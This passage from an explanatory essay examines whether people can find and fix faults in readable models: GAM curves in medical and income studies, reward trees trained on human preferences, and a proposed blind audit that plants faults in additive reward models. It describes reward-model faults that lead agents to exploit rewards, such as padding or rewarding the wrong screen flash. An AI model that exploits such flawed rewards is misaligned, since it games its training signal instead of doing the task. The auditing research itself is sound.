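A dataset contains only the pairs that people judged. Suppose that in every pair, the patient with more dependents also had more years to gain, by a matching amount. The person's choices could satisfy all the axioms, so the two curves would exist, but no recorded choice would isolate either one. Recovering the curves therefore depends on which pairs the researchers show as well as on how the person chooses.

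In the kidney surveys, researchers generated most of the pairs at random, which should keep the features from being correlated. The London trip diaries and the intensive care records of lactate and blood pressure are observational. Those datasets are much larger, but their curves depend more on how the fitting method divides credit between correlated features.

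## Whether people find faults by reading the curves

A curve is useful to an auditor only if she can tell when it is wrong, even if the data determine it well. Spotting a wrong curve is harder than predicting the model's output for a new case, which only requires reading values off the plots and adding them. Correcting a curve is harder still, because a change that fixes one prediction can spoil others. Researchers have studied these abilities mostly with GAMs that predict deaths, incomes or loan repayments. These models predict outcomes instead of preferences, but their plots look like those of an additive reward model.

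### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a fault in a readable model comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. Researchers were predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

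According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

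The rule was therefore true of patients who had already received this care, but the hospital needed a prediction to decide who should get it. If doctors had used the model to send people with asthma home, those people would have lost the treatment that made their risk low. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022) notes that such a model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

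The project's researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural network, such as retraining it without that feature. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. It might also have learned that pregnancy was protective, for example, because pregnant women received more intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

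Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a GAM with ten pairwise interaction terms to 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest and the 0.843 of logistic regression. Its asthma curve again lowered the predicted risk. The researchers already knew about this pattern, so finding it again is little evidence of how well people notice faults.

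Their other discoveries are better evidence. The original project hadn't recognised that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but didn't confirm it. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever recorded the data had entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning "normal".

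That model had 56 plots. A second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000. For the second model, Caruana and colleagues looked only at the six largest contributions to the predictions for three patients.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors can read such plots. Twelve doctors from the intensive care department of a German hospital watched a ten-minute introduction, then studied four curves and four heat maps from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care.

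The doctors were right 91% of the time when they had to read a risk from a plot or find a value that produced a given risk. They were right 83% of the time when judging statements about a plot's shape, such as whether the risk is lowest at around 20 breaths per minute. Guessing would give 50%, so doctors who understood about two-thirds of the statements and guessed the rest would be expected to score 83%. The median doctor felt "certain" of understanding the plots.

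Hegselmann and colleagues had people read a simpler model than the most accurate version. They cut the features from 714 to 34 so that people could review the plots in a reasonable time, and kept only 34 heat maps. This lowered the AUC from 0.872 to 0.850.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw plots from an explainable boosting machine, which is a type of GAM, and others saw plots from SHAP, which takes a finished model and divides each prediction among its features. The GAM group found the task less demanding and answered more questions about the plots correctly, though people can do that without knowing what the plots' numbers mean. The result favours GAMs, but SHAP was explaining a different model, an unrestricted set of boosted trees with almost the same accuracy.

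However, when Kaur and colleagues asked what the vertical axis represented on the plots for single features, only 1.9% of participants across both groups answered accurately, and another 7.5% were partly accurate. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. Someone who makes this mistake with a reward model might think a length contribution of −0.3 means that people dislike the answer, when it means only that the answer's length lowers its score relative to the average.

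Seeing how a model works can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who varied the number of features in a model and whether people could see its workings. People found it easier to predict the output of models with few features. But too much visible detail could overload them, so they followed the model even when it was wrong.

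Predicting a reward model's preference takes more work than any of these tasks, because the reader has to compare two options on every curve.

### Noticing that a curve is wrong

Hegselmann and colleagues chose four plots that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it, and asked the doctors whether they would include each one in the final model. The doctors' agreement with each other was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they did not consistently reject the contradictory plots.

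The doctors' decisions can't have followed the researchers' classification closely. If each doctor had rejected the contradictory plots 80% of the time and the other plots 20% of the time, agreement between doctors would have been around 0.36, but the 95% confidence interval for the observed agreement runs only from −0.07 to 0.10.

Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some included most of the plots and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only plots that matched what they knew. The classification was also uncertain, because the researchers had trouble deciding whether some plots contradicted medical knowledge. A clearer question, such as "Which part of this curve would harm a patient?", might have produced more agreement.

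Kaur and colleagues ran a more direct test before their survey. They altered a public dataset on incomes, trained models on it, and gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model and a display to explore. Six people used the GAM and five used SHAP. The table shows four problems in the data and how many people noticed each one:

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the average age, 38, replaced the true age | 4 of 11 |
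| One type of employer appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

Across the four problems, people noticed a problem in 11 of 44 possible cases, or one in four. They did much better on two questions that depended less on reading the plots. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and eight saw that 20 misclassified examples weren't enough to show how to improve it.

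The test was generous. Kaur and colleagues asked about the affected feature by name, so participants were already looking at the right plot, and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. One person using the GAM saw the spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

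The detection rates are imprecise because so few people took part. Four out of 11 detected the age spike, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 69%. The published counts also combine GAM and SHAP users, so they can't show which display was better for finding faults.

In the survey, about half the participants saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, and the GAM users were more sceptical than the SHAP users. But the rearranged displays didn't make people significantly more likely to mention a suspicion or less willing to use the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use. The curves kept their correct names, so this part of the study tested whether people notice an absurd ranking of features, not an absurd curve.

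People who had worked with machine learning for longer were somewhat more accurate at reading the displays and less willing to deploy the model. Kaur et al. (2024) later cited several studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused such tools or trusted them too much.

In both 2020 studies, people were much better at reading the plots than at judging whether the curves were right. A curve rarely looks wrong unless the reader already expects a different one. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because they knew asthma was dangerous, but many people could probably invent a reason why 38-year-olds earn more. Readers of a reward model may be even more tempted to explain away a strange curve, since people's preferences are often surprising and readers may have no equivalent of medical knowledge to check the curve against.

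### Editing curves by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for redrawing a GAM's curves. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line through it, or force it to rise or fall. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for the cases affected by the edit. It keeps a history so the user can undo changes.

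A doctor on the team used the program on the pneumonia model. The predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, so the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The team then removed the effect of asthma, which gave patients with asthma an average risk. They called this edit conservative because the true risk without intensive care might be higher.

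The team also smoothed out a jump in risk between ages 86 and 87. Caruana and colleagues had seen the same jump and couldn't tell whether it was an artefact or a sign that doctors treated patients over 85 differently. Editing the curve didn't settle this, but the team judged a gradual rise safer because the jump could cause patients just below it to miss out on care.

A smoother curve isn't always safer. In a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, the risk levelled off at moderately fast breathing rates and then rose again. A doctor kept the level section because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at those rates and rarely need sepsis treatment. Someone without that knowledge could easily have replaced the curve with a straight line and made the model worse.

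Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. As debt rose from 0% to 3% of income, the predicted chance of repayment rose too. Five participants thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five flattened the rise anyway, one because they wanted a consistent trend and the other because they didn't want to penalise people for having no debt. Another participant kept the rise, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first.

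All seven gave the program the highest possible rating for enjoyment. But the researchers had suggested which curves to edit, including this one, so the study shows that people can use the program, not that they can use it to find faults. The disagreement also shows that an edit can be a policy decision, because data on past loans can't settle whether a lender should penalise people who have never borrowed.

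### Editing when features are correlated

Redrawing one curve leaves the others unchanged, which can cause problems when several curves share an effect. Hegselmann and colleagues had separate curves for a patient's total coma score and for the scores that make it up, and they noted that people have to interpret such curves together.

Suppose two blood pressure measurements nearly always fall together, and training has given low values of the first a contribution of −0.4 and low values of the second +0.4. The total is right because the two cancel. A doctor who sees the first curve, and knows that low pressure is dangerous, raises the −0.4 to zero. The edit looks reasonable, but it makes a correct model wrong. Every patient with low pressure now gets an extra 0.4 points, which would turn a predicted risk of 10% into about 14%. In the intensive-care reward, the curve for mean pressure may similarly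 have offset an error in the curve for systolic pressure.

GAM Changer's feature panel gives a partial warning by comparing the patients affected by an edit with all the patients in the data and listing the features on which they differ most. In the blood pressure example, it should list the second measurement near the top. But it doesn't show how the second curve should change, and none of the edits Wang and colleagues describe tests what happens when someone changes only one of two closely related curves.

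Retraining the model after fixing one curve lets the others adjust, but this isn't always an improvement. It helps with length and facts if people care about facts rather than length, because the facts curve takes on the whole effect. But suppose the pneumonia model had split the benefit of intensive care equally between asthma and wheezing, with −0.3 for each. Setting the asthma curve to zero would leave wheezing patients with an incorrect −0.3. Retraining without asthma could make that −0.6, because the wheezing curve would take on the rest of the effect. An editor therefore needs to know *why* a curve is wrong before choosing how to fix it.

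Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to these faults. The held-out pneumonia patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would seem less accurate. Similarly, if the judges in both the training and test data preferred padded answers, removing a reward model's reward for padding would lower its measured accuracy, even if the developer had good reason to do so.

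### Reward trees

Researchers have searched for faults in reward trees, another kind of readable reward model. A reward tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a situation, such as whether a car is near its goal, and the results determine the reward. Unlike an additive model, a tree can represent interactions between features, but a feature's effect may be spread over many branches.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, trained reward trees on people's preferences between simulated episodes. In one task, a car had to drive to a goal. With a tree trained on preferences from 62 people, the car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no attempt to.

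The reason is that the tree gave 0.613 points per step for being close to the goal, but also 0.254 points per step for facing away from a distant goal while staying in a narrow corridor. By these figures, one successful 200-step episode earned about 63 points, while an episode of the same length in which the car faced away from the goal the whole time earned about 51. In the training examples, the car always started facing right, so most of the successful episodes showed it driving straight ahead. The model rewarded staying in the corridor because it often accompanied success.

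The diagnosis is convincing, but Bewley and Lecue made it after watching the car fail, so they already knew that the tree had a fault and roughly what the fault did. The 62 participants only supplied preferences and never inspected the tree.

In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) looked for faults that behaviour might not reveal. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart on a section of track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far. The tree's tests mostly concerned the pole's angle, and none clearly captured the limit on the cart's position.

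In ordinary tests, a policy trained on this reward got the maximum score of 200. When the cart started near the edge of the permitted section, the score fell to about 8, compared with 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. Reading the tree could therefore reveal a fault that ordinary tests would miss. However, Kalra and Brown already knew the data were biased in this way, so they knew what to look for.

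Kalra and Brown's study of Beam Rider, a video game about shooting enemy ships, is closer to a real discovery. They looked at the frames that a decision tree sorted most confidently to each side. The tree gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit a ship and none when it had hit. The screen flashes yellow both when a shot hits and when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently confused the two. Agents trained on the reward moved to the edge of the screen and never fired. A neural network trained on the same preferences led to the same behaviour, but Kalra and Brown couldn't diagnose the problem in the network before training an agent.

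The trees also became harder to read as the tasks became more complex. Three questions were enough for the pole-balancing task, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how a tree with four levels of questions sorted images of digits. In the video games, the best scores came from averaging the rewards at all the tree's leaves, so no single path explains the result.

An additive model of the pole task would give the cart's position its own plot, and the curve would be nearly flat. This might make it easier to notice that position barely affects the reward than in a tree, which would simply have no question about position. But a flat curve also looks harmless, and a reader would have to remember that the cart's position is supposed to matter.

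### A blind test with planted faults

Researchers who inspect their own models have advantages over an outside auditor. They know how they collected the data, have as much time as they want, and often know that something is wrong. They also choose which discoveries to publish, so readers don't learn how many faults they missed or how many harmless curves they suspected. A plausible explanation of a curve can still be wrong, just as a plausible name for an internal feature can.

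A blind test hides faults in a model and asks people who don't know about them to find them. Kaur and colleagues came close to this with their income data, but their questions pointed people to the affected features. There doesn't seem to be a published blind test of an additive reward model. One could build it from existing comparisons between answers, with about 14 rated qualities as features. The researchers would train some models on the original data and others on data with faults like these:

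- In some of the pairs, they change the recorded choice so that the longer answer wins. The length curve should rise clearly.
- They replace missing accuracy ratings for popular answers with the average, which should produce a spike like the one at age 38.
- They reward an unusual property that appears in only one answer in a thousand, so that the fault lies at the sparse end of a curve.
- They divide a fault between two correlated qualities, so that neither curve looks very wrong by itself.
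- They reward false answers only when the tone is confident. A model without an interaction term can't show this directly, so the test would measure how often auditors wrongly approve a model whose curves look fine.

Auditors would receive a model at random, without knowing whether it had a fault. Researchers need to include models trained on the original data to measure false alarms, because someone who marks every curve as suspicious will find every visible fault. Someone who marks seven of the 14 curves at random will find a fault in a single curve half the time. An audit should count as a success only if the auditor names the feature, the range of values and the direction of the error. Some faults will occur naturally in the original data, so researchers should check unexpected reports instead of automatically counting them as false alarms.

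Other auditors would need to examine the same data by different means. One group could use SHAP on an unrestricted reward model. Another could read high-scoring answers and write new ones to score, which is how developers already find many faults. Every auditor should have the same amount of time. Distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 40% rate would take about 95 independent audits per group, far more than the 11 people Kaur and colleagues observed.

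The same auditors could be tested on prediction and repair. Before looking for faults, they would predict which of two new answers the model would score higher, and how much an answer's score would change if it were 200 words longer. Afterwards, they would correct the faults they had found. The researchers would grade each repair on new comparisons whose original choices had not been altered, because a correct repair would score badly on test data that contained the planted fault. They could then use the repaired model to pick the highest-scoring of several hundred answers and check whether the padding or the confident falsehoods had returned.
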